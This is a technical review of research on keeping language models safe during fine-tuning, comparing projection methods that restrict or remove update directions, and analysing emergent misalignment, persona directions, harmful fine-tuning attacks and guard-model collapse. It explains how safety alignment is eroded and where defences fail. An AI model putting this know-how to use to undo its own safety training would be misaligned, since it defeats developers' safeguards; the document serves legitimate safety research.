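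The results at low rank fit this calculation. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept 1% of the alignment directions in Llama-2-7B, harmfulness was 1.81 after harmful training and accuracy was 21% after useful training. Without any fine-tuning, the scores were 1.74 and 20%, so the restriction prevented most of the harm by blocking most learning, whether harmful or useful.

Tall matrices have even lower coverage. Some of Llama-2-7B's matrices have 11,008 outputs and 4,096 inputs, and Ponkshe and colleagues set the rank as a fraction of the smaller number. At their highest setting, 99%, the subspace has 4,055 dimensions, or 37% of the output space. This may explain why keeping "99%" of random directions still lowered the harmfulness of the harmful update from 3.41 to 3.03.

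The linear result applies to the alignment delta and the controls. A forbidden subspace from a separate harmful training run could capture much more of a new harmful update. Even then, the two rules would differ a lot if T remained small. With 1% of the update's energy in T and 60% in F, the difference would be at least 48%.

Numerical rounding may also have spread the energy out. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.00001, much smaller than that gap, so rounding would have cancelled many of the steps and distorted the update's direction unless the software kept a more precise copy of the weights. Repeating the measurement with 32-bit weights would show how much of the even spread comes from learning.

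The leading alignment directions changed behaviour more than random ones did, although they held no more energy. Coverage could therefore be higher if it were measured with an inner product that weights each direction by its effect on the model's predictions, such as the one defined by the Fisher matrix.

### Do useful and harmful updates use different directions?

Testing for separation means comparing subspaces from different kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues calculated the mode subspace overlap for each pair among the alignment, useful and harmful updates. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since both change safety, though in opposite directions.

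This is a problem for any method that takes T from useful training and F from harmful training.

However, the useful and harmful runs both started from the same chat model and used the same optimiser settings, while the alignment delta came from a different starting point and a much longer training process. Some of the overlap between the useful and harmful updates could reflect their shared starting point. Adding a second useful dataset and a second harmful one would help show whether safety affects the geometry. If it does, the two harmful updates should overlap more with each other than with the useful ones.

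In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, although the two started from different weights. The shared starting point therefore cannot explain that result. Run length could still matter, because a short run may have less settled leading directions. With 32 examples per step, the useful run had 625 steps and the harmful run only 125.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), a study of single gradients, seems to show clearer separation. It used two datasets with identical answers containing insecure code. In one dataset, the user's request gave an educational reason for wanting such code. Earlier work had found that only the dataset without this reason made models broadly misaligned. For one weight matrix of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients within a dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often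 perpendicular or opposed.

Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before calculating the cosines, which can make similar gradients appear opposed. Suppose the average gradients for the two datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If the mean weights both datasets equally, the remaining averages are always exact opposites. Because the answers were identical, the experiment still suggests that the request's wording affects the gradient, but it does not show that the original gradients conflict.

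Even real opposition would not help a projector, because a gradient and its negative span the same line.

### Does fine-tuning erase the safety directions?

Perin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the leading directions of the alignment delta. They trained several versions of Llama-2-7B for safety, using from 22,500 to 65,600 preference examples, then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K. Afterwards, the version trained on the fewest safety examples answered 53% of harmful requests, compared with 15% for the version trained on the most.

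For each version of the model, the researchers measured how much of the change from the base model lay in the leading alignment directions, before and after fine-tuning. This share always fell after fine-tuning, and it generally fell further in models that lost more safety. The reported values are shares of the change's length, so squaring them gives shares of its energy.

But the share would also fall if fine-tuning left the alignment change intact and simply added an unrelated one. Suppose the added change is perpendicular to the alignment delta, spreads evenly over all output directions, as in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, and makes up 68% of the total energy. For the model with 65,600 examples, this predicts:

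| Leading directions | Energy share before | Energy share after, measured | Energy share after, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 64.8% | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| 2,000 | 92.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The 68% figure is fitted to the data, but this single number closely reproduces all four measurements. The calculation is approximate because the published values are averages over many matrices. It works about as well for the other three models if alignment makes up roughly 16%, 21% and 23% of the total energy instead of 32%.

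Dilution therefore explains the measurement without assuming any erasure. It also explains why more safety training improves the measure, since a larger alignment change makes up more of the total change after the same fine-tuning. The close fit is separate evidence that a mathematics update spreads across the alignment directions almost as if it were random.

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even if it leaves the alignment change intact, because movement in other directions can also affect refusal. Perin and colleagues plotted the rate of harmful answers over a plane containing the safety direction and the average fine-tuning direction. The original chat model was in a narrow safe region, and fine-tuning moved it out. When they applied their extrapolation method, LoX, before fine-tuning, the model moved into a wider safe region.

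After fine-tuning on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, the model gave harmful answers 7% of the time with LoX and 52% without it. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 9% and 63%. Results were less consistent for an attack that trains the model to be absolutely obedient. Three runs with LoX gave rates of 12%, 38% and 77%. In the model trained on the fewest safety examples, LoX raised the average rate from 69% to 81%.

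LoX used six directions, and keeping only those from the alignment delta was enough to reproduce the chat model's refusals. This is good evidence that the safety effect of alignment is low-rank, but it doesn't show that those directions affect only safety. Before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and some of its refusals were just "No".

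### Can a safety change avoid general ability?

Mou and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that it can. They trained models only on jailbreak prompts and safe responses, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3. Models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

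LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. Yet its changes moved the model's internal activations less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreaks. This would be expected if the safety change acted mostly on input directions that ordinary prompts use little.

Their subspace measurement is less informative because their figure for LoRA, typically below 0.1, is close to what unrelated directions would produce. Two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions would give an overlap matrix with a largest entry of about 0.04, and the largest entry across all matrices of such a model would be about 0.06.

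LoRA's design makes low overlap with the original weights likely. Mou and colleagues compared input-side directions, and the input directions of a LoRA update BA all lie in the span of A's rows, which normally start at random. Training can still change A, and LoRA updates for finance and computer code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did, so the training data had some effect. But low overlap alone is not evidence of a special safety subspace.

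Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the model's existing weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety updates with later useful and harmful updates. A safety update could avoid the directions the model already relies on most and still share directions with later updates.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, make the stronger claim that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general ability. They construct a safety vector, the difference between a safe model and a less safe version of it. They then run the safe model on 128 harmful prompts paired with refusals, take the leading output directions of its activations, and project the safety vector onto them. Adding the projected vector to a fine-tuned model restores its refusals.

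In one test, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data to make it safer raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 98%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of this training update to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate and an instruction-following score of 81.9. The projection evidently kept what the model needed for these refusals and removed most of what harmed its instruction following.

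But, as with Safe LoRA, the benefit could come from shrinking the change rather than its direction. Comparisons with a shortened version of the full safety vector and with a random subspace of the same rank would distinguish these explanations. One baseline randomly dropped entries of the vector, but it enlarged the remaining ones to compensate.

The evidence for the claim of stability is that the same method restored refusals after several kinds of fine-tuning. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to classify news, its AdvBench refusal rate was 4%. The method raised it to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. This shows that the directions remained useful for repairing the model, but the subspace could still have rotated. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the angle between the subspaces before and after fine-tuning, or between the subspaces for safety and general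 ability.

Their mathematical argument for isolation assumes what it is meant to prove. They claim that the part of the safety vector that suppresses general ability will not appear among the leading directions, because that part does not affect safety. But the leading directions of activations are those with the most energy, and harmful prompts also involve grammar, topic and format.

The subspace is also not always small. At one setting, two matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they kept, so one of them kept more than 30%. The method can also amplify directions. A weight of 1.5 on the leading direction multiplies movement along it by 2.25, because the formula applies the weight twice. As with LoX, part of the benefit may come from moving further in a known safe direction, which a projector cannot do.

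### Low-dimensional activations

A behaviour's representation can be low-dimensional without being separate from those of other behaviours. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* trained Gemma3-4B, a model that takes images and text as input, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about images. Ten directions captured 60–70% of the variance in its activations, which the paper interprets as a low-dimensional misalignment subspace.

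The calculation uses the fine-tuned model's activations, not their difference from the original model's. It therefore measures how concentrated the activations are overall, including whatever the two models share. If the original model's activations on the same questions were just as concentrated, the ten directions would reveal little about misalignment. Applying the SVD to the difference would be a better test.

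In the paper, subtracting a multiple of the average difference from the model's activations lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, on a scale of 0 to 100. A single direction therefore accounts for some of the behaviour. At another layer, steering with the same strength only lowered the score to 69.1, perhaps because the steering made the answers less coherent. Further training on harmless data worked better, lowering the score to 40.8.

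Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the mathematics and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than activations on the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. This is evidence against a distinct harmful region among the strongest directions.

According to its formula, this comparison also applies the SVD to raw activations. If all prompts share a large average activation, the leading direction mostly reflects that average, and any two sets of prompts will overlap. Subtracting a common average first would make the comparison more sensitive to harm. The results so far are compatible with a small harmful component inside a much larger shared one, which would also explain why steering can work.

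Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly influence refusal in a particular model, but they object to the further assumption that these directions form a stable subspace that researchers can edit without affecting anything else.

### How far the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, so most of the apparent conflict is between their interpretations:

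| Study | Comparison | Side or space | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | alignment, useful and harmful updates | output side; activations | mean squared cosine |
| Mou and colleagues | safety update and original weights | input side | largest entry of the overlap matrix |
| Perin and colleagues | alignment delta and total weight change | output side | share of length |
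| Zhou and colleagues | models with and without the projected safety vector | output side | refusal and ability scores |
| *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* | directions within one set of activations | activations | share of variance |
| Giordani | gradients from two datasets | one weight matrix | individual cosines |

None of these measures is a full list of principal angles. Of these studies, only the one by Ponkshe and colleagues compares an alignment subspace with a separately estimated harmful one in the same model. It summarises each comparison with a single average, which could hide a direction the two subspaces fully share.

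The studies disagree most clearly about whether safety is separate from general ability. Zhou and colleagues improved refusals with almost no loss of ability by adding a change whose effect on safety they already knew. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered an update whose effect they did not know, and could not remove harm without losing usefulness. This difference in method matters because adding a vector fixes its sign and projecting does not, so a direction can be useful for adding a change but useless for filtering an update.

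The training methods also differ. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, which can spread an update over thousands of directions. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight output directions per matrix, so a small T and F could in principle cover all of it. The linear energy found in full fine-tuning does not rule this out, but the LoRA directions would have to fall inside T or F, and random directions almost never would.

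For full fine-tuning, the evidence suggests that neither condition for close agreement between restriction and removal is met. Coverage is low unless the subspaces are very large or come from data much like the new training data. Separation is also doubtful because useful and harmful updates overlap more than expected by chance, though the smallest angle between them can't be determined from the published averages.

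Researchers could measure both conditions directly by estimating T from a clean run and F from a harmful run, both starting from the same chat model. They could then report every principal angle between T and F, and how much of a third update, trained on mixed data, T and F together cover. Repeating each run with a new random seed would show how much of any overlap comes from the data and how much from the shared starting point.

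## Does it matter where and when the projection is applied?

Ponkshe and colleagues split updates into parts after training had finished. A method can also project the gradient at every step, or the activations during training. The same subspace can produce very different models depending on which of these a method projects. Timing matters too, because the directions that safe behaviour depends on can change as the weights are updated.

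### Projecting a layer's output or its gradient

A linear layer with weights W maps an input x to the output Wx. Let P be the projector onto a forbidden output direction. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W is δxᵀ. Projecting the forbidden direction out of this gradient leaves (I − P)δxᵀ.

Suppose instead that the method projects the output during training, so that later layers receive (I − P)Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is again (I − P)δxᵀ, where δ is now the gradient with respect to the projected output. Projecting the output therefore projects the gradient, but it also changes the forward pass because it removes whatever the layer already produced along the forbidden direction.

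For example, let the second output be forbidden, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and let the input be (1, 1). Training may also change an earlier layer so that the input becomes (2, 1). If W stays the same, the outputs are:

| What the method projects | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (2, 1) | Second row of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | (1, 3) | (2, 5) | frozen |
| The output | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | frozen |

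If the method projects only the gradient, later layers still receive the 3 and can learn to rely on it. The earlier layer can also raise it to 5, even though the second row of W never changes.

Language models have many such layers. Each one adds its output to a running vector called the **residual stream**, which later layers read. If only one layer's gradient is projected, the other layers can still write along the forbidden direction. Projecting the stream itself removes everything earlier layers wrote along that direction, but later layers can write along it again.

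Restricting activations to trusted directions is rarely practical. Limiting a 5,120-dimensional residual stream to ten directions would delete nearly all the information in it, and the model would stop working. The same limit on weight updates would block most learning but leave the original model intact.

### Removing a persona during training

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call **emergent misalignment**. Nadaf tried to prevent this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by removing the persona directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one.

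Nadaf found these directions by having the original model read the same response after a description of each speaker, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. Because the response was the same, the difference reflects the description and not the content of the answer.

The experiments used different numbers of directions. The four-dimensional persona subspaces that Nadaf compared across subject areas combine 24 layers. For the activation experiment, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of at most four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and removed it from the residual stream at every token during training. For the gradient experiment, Nadaf combined these three subspaces into one of at most 12 dimensions and removed it from the gradient of the LoRA matrices B, which set the output directions of the update.

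The gradient experiment also trained only two of the seven types of weight matrix, the two that write to the residual stream, so it needs its own baseline. A larger Qwen model judged the answers and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The last column gives the share of answers about the training topic that showed the trained behaviour.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Trained behaviour |
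|---|---|---|
| All seven matrix types | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona directions removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Two matrix types | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona directions removed from the gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only persona directions kept in the gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The gradient projection failed, as the one-layer example would suggest. The model could still read the persona directions, and changes in earlier layers could still alter the signal along them. Adam might also have moved part of the update back into the blocked subspace, but this is a less likely explanation because, in a related experiment with the same kind of filter, the share of B's energy in the blocked subspace fell from 17.1% to 0.08%.

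The last two rows compare removal and restriction on the same subspace. Removing the persona directions left misalignment unchanged. When only those directions were kept (at most 12 out of 5,120), more than a tenth of answers were still misaligned. An update can therefore produce misalignment by writing along the persona directions, but it can also do so without them.

The related experiment used a different subspace, built from the directions in which the weights of three misaligned models had changed. Nadaf measured the margin, defined as the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Removing eight of these directions from the gradient lowered the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at writing convincing bad characters when asked. The choice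 of subspace therefore matters for gradients too, but no gradient projection had nearly as large an effect as the activation projection.

### What the 0.0% leaves open

The random-subspace control shows that removing a few arbitrary directions is not enough. However, four random directions hold on average only 0.08% of the residual stream's energy, much less than the persona directions hold. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions.

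The loss of the trained behaviour is a more serious problem. The projection may have removed something specific to misalignment, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play any bad character. The two columns in the table don't distinguish these explanations, because both come from the same alignment rating, so anything that raises the rating of every answer will lower both. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities after this training.

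A third possibility is that the model learned the bad behaviour in a form that works only while the projection is on. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the original signal along the persona directions returned. That signal could have pushed the model back towards its usual behaviour. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would check this, but Nadaf does not list such a test.

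*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that several common remedies leave models with no misaligned answers on standard tests, but the misalignment returns when the prompt resembles the harmful training data. The same could happen with Nadaf's model. Questions about finance are the most obvious cue for it, and none of its 236 scored answers to them showed the trained behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but other cues could still trigger the behaviour.

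The main result held up under several changes. With the projection, misalignment was 0.02% after a second pass over the data, compared with 25.3% without it. With training data about extreme sports, misalignment was 0.0% with the projection and 25.9% without it. It also stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf first removed the persona directions' overlap with the direction of the model's normal assistant character.

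Adding the leading persona direction to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment to 45.4% at the highest strength that left answers coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, regardless of what the projection removed during training.

All these results come from one model trained with LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found that projecting out a persona direction during training reduced misalignment. They too used Qwen2.5 models, but of other sizes and with a different training method. In a 7B model, with one training run per condition, steering away from the direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Steering subtracts a fixed amount instead of setting the component to zero, and they suggest that training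 compensates for the subtraction.

The closest earlier method is concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025). According to Nadaf, it also projects directions out of activations during training and reduced misalignment about tenfold. Nadaf's method gets its directions from the original model alone, but concept ablation fine-tuning finds them by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, so developers must first produce a misaligned model.

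Nadaf also cites two methods that penalise movement along bad directions without blocking it completely. With one, training shifted to other directions that had the same effect. With the other, misalignment returned during a second pass over the data.

### Editing the finished weights

Developers might prefer to train normally and remove the bad directions afterwards. Nadaf tried three edits of this kind, and none worked.

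One edit removed the persona directions from the weight changes of three misaligned models. There was little to remove, because these directions held only about 0.3% of the change, close to the 0.23% of its energy that twelve random directions out of 5,120 would hold on average. Ponkshe and colleagues also found low coverage, in a different setting.

In another edit, Nadaf looked for a direction that represents a misaligned assistant but not the ability to portray a villain. Removing it from the original model lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and a similar margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The edit therefore reduced the ability more than the misalignment, although the difference was too uncertain to rule out zero.

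The last edit removed the persona directions from the six matrices that write to the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then added the leading persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses. The misalignment margin began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model and then rose about 21% faster. When Nadaf re-extracted the persona directions from the edited model, about 97% of their energy lay in the subspace that the edit had removed from the matrices.

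The model wasn't trained further after the edit, so the directions had no chance to re-form, though Nadaf describes them as having done so. The edit changed only 6 of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the other 90 could still write along the persona directions. The dose test also adds the direction after the edited matrices have acted, and nearly all later layers read it as before, so the edit was unlikely to raise the required dose. The test shows that changing a few writing matrices doesn't stop a model from reading a direction, but it is weak evidence that every edit to finished weights must fail.

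Nadaf limits the conclusion to edits of this type. The subspace built from the misaligned models' own weight changes had some effect during training, but Nadaf did not try removing it after training.

Projecting the persona directions out of a misaligned model's activations after training, while it generated answers, reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%. With random directions projected out instead, misalignment was 28.2%. Removing the persona directions throughout training was much more effective, but it also kept the model from learning the behaviour it was meant to learn.

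### Why random updates should be harmless

A subspace calculated before training can also go out of date. Springer and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of projection methods.

They begin with a null model in which the update has length η and a random direction. The sensitive subspace is again the span of the d leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix H for a safe behaviour. The expected harm is η² tr(H)/(2n), where tr(H) is the sum of H's eigenvalues and n is the number of weights. The sensitive subspace contains about d/n of the update's squared length, or 0.00006% with 1.7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive dimensions.

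Ordinary fine-tuning often damages safety, which would almost never happen if real updates were like this. Springer and colleagues therefore conclude that real updates are not random and that the geometry changes during training.

### How a harmless start can lead to harm

The explanation that Springer and colleagues propose depends on how the gradient changes as the model moves. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, K the matrix of its second derivatives, and P the projector onto the sensitive subspace. Their **alignment instability condition** has three parts:

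1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the d leading eigenvalues of H are large, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** Pg is close to zero, so training starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the length of H^{1/2}PKg is at least some positive number γ, so the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace as training proceeds.

Their theorem describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Kg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Kg. This is like the motion of an object with constant acceleration. After a short time t, the change in the weights is

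−tg + ½t²Kg,

plus an error that grows with t³. Projecting this onto the sensitive subspace nearly eliminates the first term, because Pg is close to zero. The second term leaves a drift of ½t²PKg, which grows with the square of time. Harm grows with the square of the drift, so it is about γ²t⁴/8 or more.

A toy model has an ordinary weight a and a sensitive weight b, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and the harm is 50b². The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only a. But the gradient for b equals a, so b begins to fall as a rises. After a short training time t, a is about t, b is about −t²/2 and the harm is about 12.5t⁴. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore increases the harm about 16-fold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

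If the initial gradient pointed partly into the sensitive subspace, the drift would grow with t and the harm with t². Harm that grows with t⁴ starts more slowly and then accelerates, and Springer and colleagues suggest this explains why safety failures can appear sudden.

### What the proof establishes

The stated conditions imply the drift result but not the harm result. Springer and colleagues estimate harm from the Fisher matrix at the starting weights, and the error in this estimate can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can be as large as t³. The predicted harm scales as t⁴, which is smaller than t³ when t is small, so the error could cancel it.

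The toy model shows that this can happen. If the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the harm is 50(b + a²/2)², the Fisher matrix and the sensitive direction at the start are the same as before, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the safe models now lie along the curve b = −a²/2, and training happens to follow it closely. At t = 0.2, the weights have moved into the originally sensitive subspace, yet the harm is only 0.000002.

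An appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate, bounds the rotation with the Davis–Kahan theorem, and adds the requirement that curvature coupling outweigh a term for the rotation. Rotation can therefore decide whether there is any harm at all, although the main text describes it as only a minor correction. This version still contains the t³ error.

Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is already optimal for the safe behaviour, which they describe as an idealisation. In another appendix, they replace this assumption with a weaker condition that also allows a cubic error.

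### Projecting at every step

The theorem covers unprojected training that starts in a safe direction, including a method that checks the gradient once, for example to choose training data, and then trains normally. It does not cover a method that removes the sensitive directions from every step.

If the projection acts on the final step, after Adam and weight decay, then no step has a component in the original sensitive subspace, and neither does their sum, however much the gradient turns. Springer and colleagues write that training will return to sensitive regions unless the projection is updated as the sensitive subspace changes. This is incorrect for the original subspace, but other directions may still become sensitive as the weights change.

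The toy model separates the two effects. The table gives the harm at t = 0.2 for both versions:

| Training | Safe models on a straight line: 50b² | Safe models on a curve: 50(b + a²/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.020 | 0.000002 |
| Original sensitive direction removed at every step | 0 | 0.020 |
| Sensitive direction re-estimated every 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 |

The fixed projection prevents all the harm when the safe models lie on a straight line. If they lie on a curve, it causes harm because it stops b from following the curve. Re-estimating the sensitive direction every 0.05 units of time reduces that harm to about a sixteenth.

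The faster the sensitive subspace rotates, the more often it must be re-estimated. The leading update directions in Deng and colleagues' clean run rotated noticeably within 60 steps, but the sensitive subspace may rotate at a different rate.

A re-estimated Fisher matrix, however, measures changes from the current model's predictions, not from those of the original model. If the model has already become less safe, a new projection protects its damaged behaviour as well. In the toy model, re-estimation slows the departure from the curve but does not bring the weights back to it.

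### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues tested whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank and whether overlap with it predicts harm. They did not measure harm at successive times, so their experiments do not test the fourth-power law. They also did not estimate the curvature coupling γ, which they think would take too much computation.

For the first test, they took gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection, and found a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is automatic, because the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues if each answer contributes one gradient. The steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

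Nadaf found a similar concentration by a different method. Small movements along the eight directions taken from the misaligned models' weight changes altered the original model's predictions about seven times as much as movements along random directions did. A few of the eight accounted for most of the effect.

For the second test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, vᵀHv, where v is the compressed weight change. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The harmfulness scores for Llama-3.2-3B were:

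| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, datasets that did more damage generally had higher overlap scores. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which scored close to the harmless datasets despite a harmfulness of 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap score was not clearly related to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new leading directions, or that predicting its effects requires second-order information, but they tested neither explanation.

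They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the LoRA scores for mathematics and dialogue summaries are slightly below the original model's.

Even for full fine-tuning, the overlap score doesn't show whether the update drifted gradually into the sensitive subspace or pointed into it all along. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that changes the weights more will score higher even if the direction is the same. Dividing by the squared length would show whether direction matters.

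Nadaf's measurements of the first training step raise doubts about initial orthogonality, at least for emergent misalignment. The first step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient of the misalignment margin, an angle of almost 89 degrees, but that cosine is several thousand times larger than a random direction would give. Across prompts, the first step predicted where the margin would move during training, with a correlation of about 0.8. The predictable part of that movement was about as large at step 20 as at step 375.

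This does not look like a slow start followed by rapid acceleration. But the margin is not the theorem's measure of harm, and by step 20 training may already have passed the short period the theorem covers. Harmless chat data also had a slightly larger cosine than insecure code, so most of this first-step effect is not specific to bad training data.

### A fixed subspace in guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. In a second version of the fine-tuning, they penalized movement of the activations within a 32-dimensional safety subspace. They computed this subspace mainly from the difference between the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and kept it fixed.

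During training, the method changed only the weights on its 32 directions. It re-estimated them every 50 steps, or about three times in a run of fewer than 200 steps. Hossain and colleagues call these Fisher weights, but the formula averages the squared activation along each direction, which measures how strongly the model uses that direction, not how sensitive its predictions are to it.

They counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching for keywords:

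| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The collapse of Granite Guardian, the most striking result, may be a numerical failure rather than a change in safety geometry. After fine-tuning, the distance between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, as was the cosine similarity with its original activations. None of its 20 answers was a refusal or harmful. A failure that set every activation to zero would produce the same figures. Checking whether the model could still answer ordinary questions would help to rule this out.

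LlamaGuard's refusal counts are hard to interpret because guard models usually return a label such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal. The original LlamaGuard refused only one prompt, and fine-tuning raised its count.

WildGuard is a better test because Hossain and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on four larger sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. Yet the activations moved almost as far within the safety subspace with the penalty as without it (17.17 against 17.21). The penalty evidently reduced successful attacks by some means other than keeping the activations near their original positions.

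Hossain and colleagues argue that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts matters more than the distance moved. WildGuard's results only partly support this. The distance between the two groups fell from 11.0 to 7.9 after fine-tuning and recovered to 8.6 with the penalty. But when the researchers divided this distance by the spread within each group, the resulting measure of separation rose slightly after fine-tuning, even though refusals fell from seven to one.

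None of these runs recomputed the safety subspace as the model changed. Repeating them with the same penalty but re-extracting the subspace every 50 steps would show how much of the remaining damage comes from outdated directions.

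## What can be done when the two operations disagree?

Restriction and removal differ when part of the update is unclassified or when T and F overlap. Most remedies deal with one of these problems better than the other:

| Remedy | Unclassified directions | Overlap between T and F |
|---|---|---|
| Apply both rules | deletes them | deletes some or all of it |
| Choose directions by both criteria | leaves most of them out at the start | favours directions that harm uses little |
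| Shrink instead of deleting | shrinks them | ignores it, since there is no separate F |
| Remove only on conflict | keeps them | deletes only movement with the wrong sign |
| Give each behaviour its own parameters | leaves none | makes T and F perpendicular |

### Applying both rules

A cautious developer could restrict the update to T and also remove F from it. Both orders delete the unclassified part, but they treat overlap differently. Let T be the first axis of a plane, let F be the line through (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees from T, and let the update be (4, 0):

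| Order | After one step | After both steps | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict, then remove | (4, 0) | (3, −1.73) | part of it lies outside T |
| Remove, then restrict | (3, −1.73) | (3, 0) | it has a forbidden component of 1.5 |

The order of the projectors makes no difference if they commute (P_T P_F = P_F P_T). In the plane for a principal angle θ, one product has cos θ sin θ in the upper right corner and zero in the lower left, and the other has these entries swapped. The projectors therefore commute only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

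Repeating the two steps gradually removes the remaining fault. In the example, each round multiplies the trusted entry by sin² 60° = 0.75, so it goes from 4 to 3, 2.25 and 1.69, and approaches zero. Zero is the only vector in this plane that lies in T and is perpendicular to F. *Characterizing arbitrarily slow convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2007) recounts von Neumann's proof that alternating projections between two subspaces approach the projection onto their intersection. Here the subspaces are T and the orthogonal complement of F, so their intersection contains the directions in T that are perpendicular to F.

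The speed of convergence depends on the **Friedrichs angle**, the smallest principal angle between two subspaces after excluding the directions they share. If its cosine is c, the largest possible error after n rounds is c²ⁿ⁻¹ times the length of the update. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) credits the upper bound to Aronszajn and the proof that it is exact to Kayalar and Weinert. Replacing F by its complement turns each angle θ into 90° − θ, so c is the sine of the largest angle below 90° between T and F. *A residual-iteration framework for alternating projections between affine subspaces* (2025) uses the same exchange of sine and cosine.

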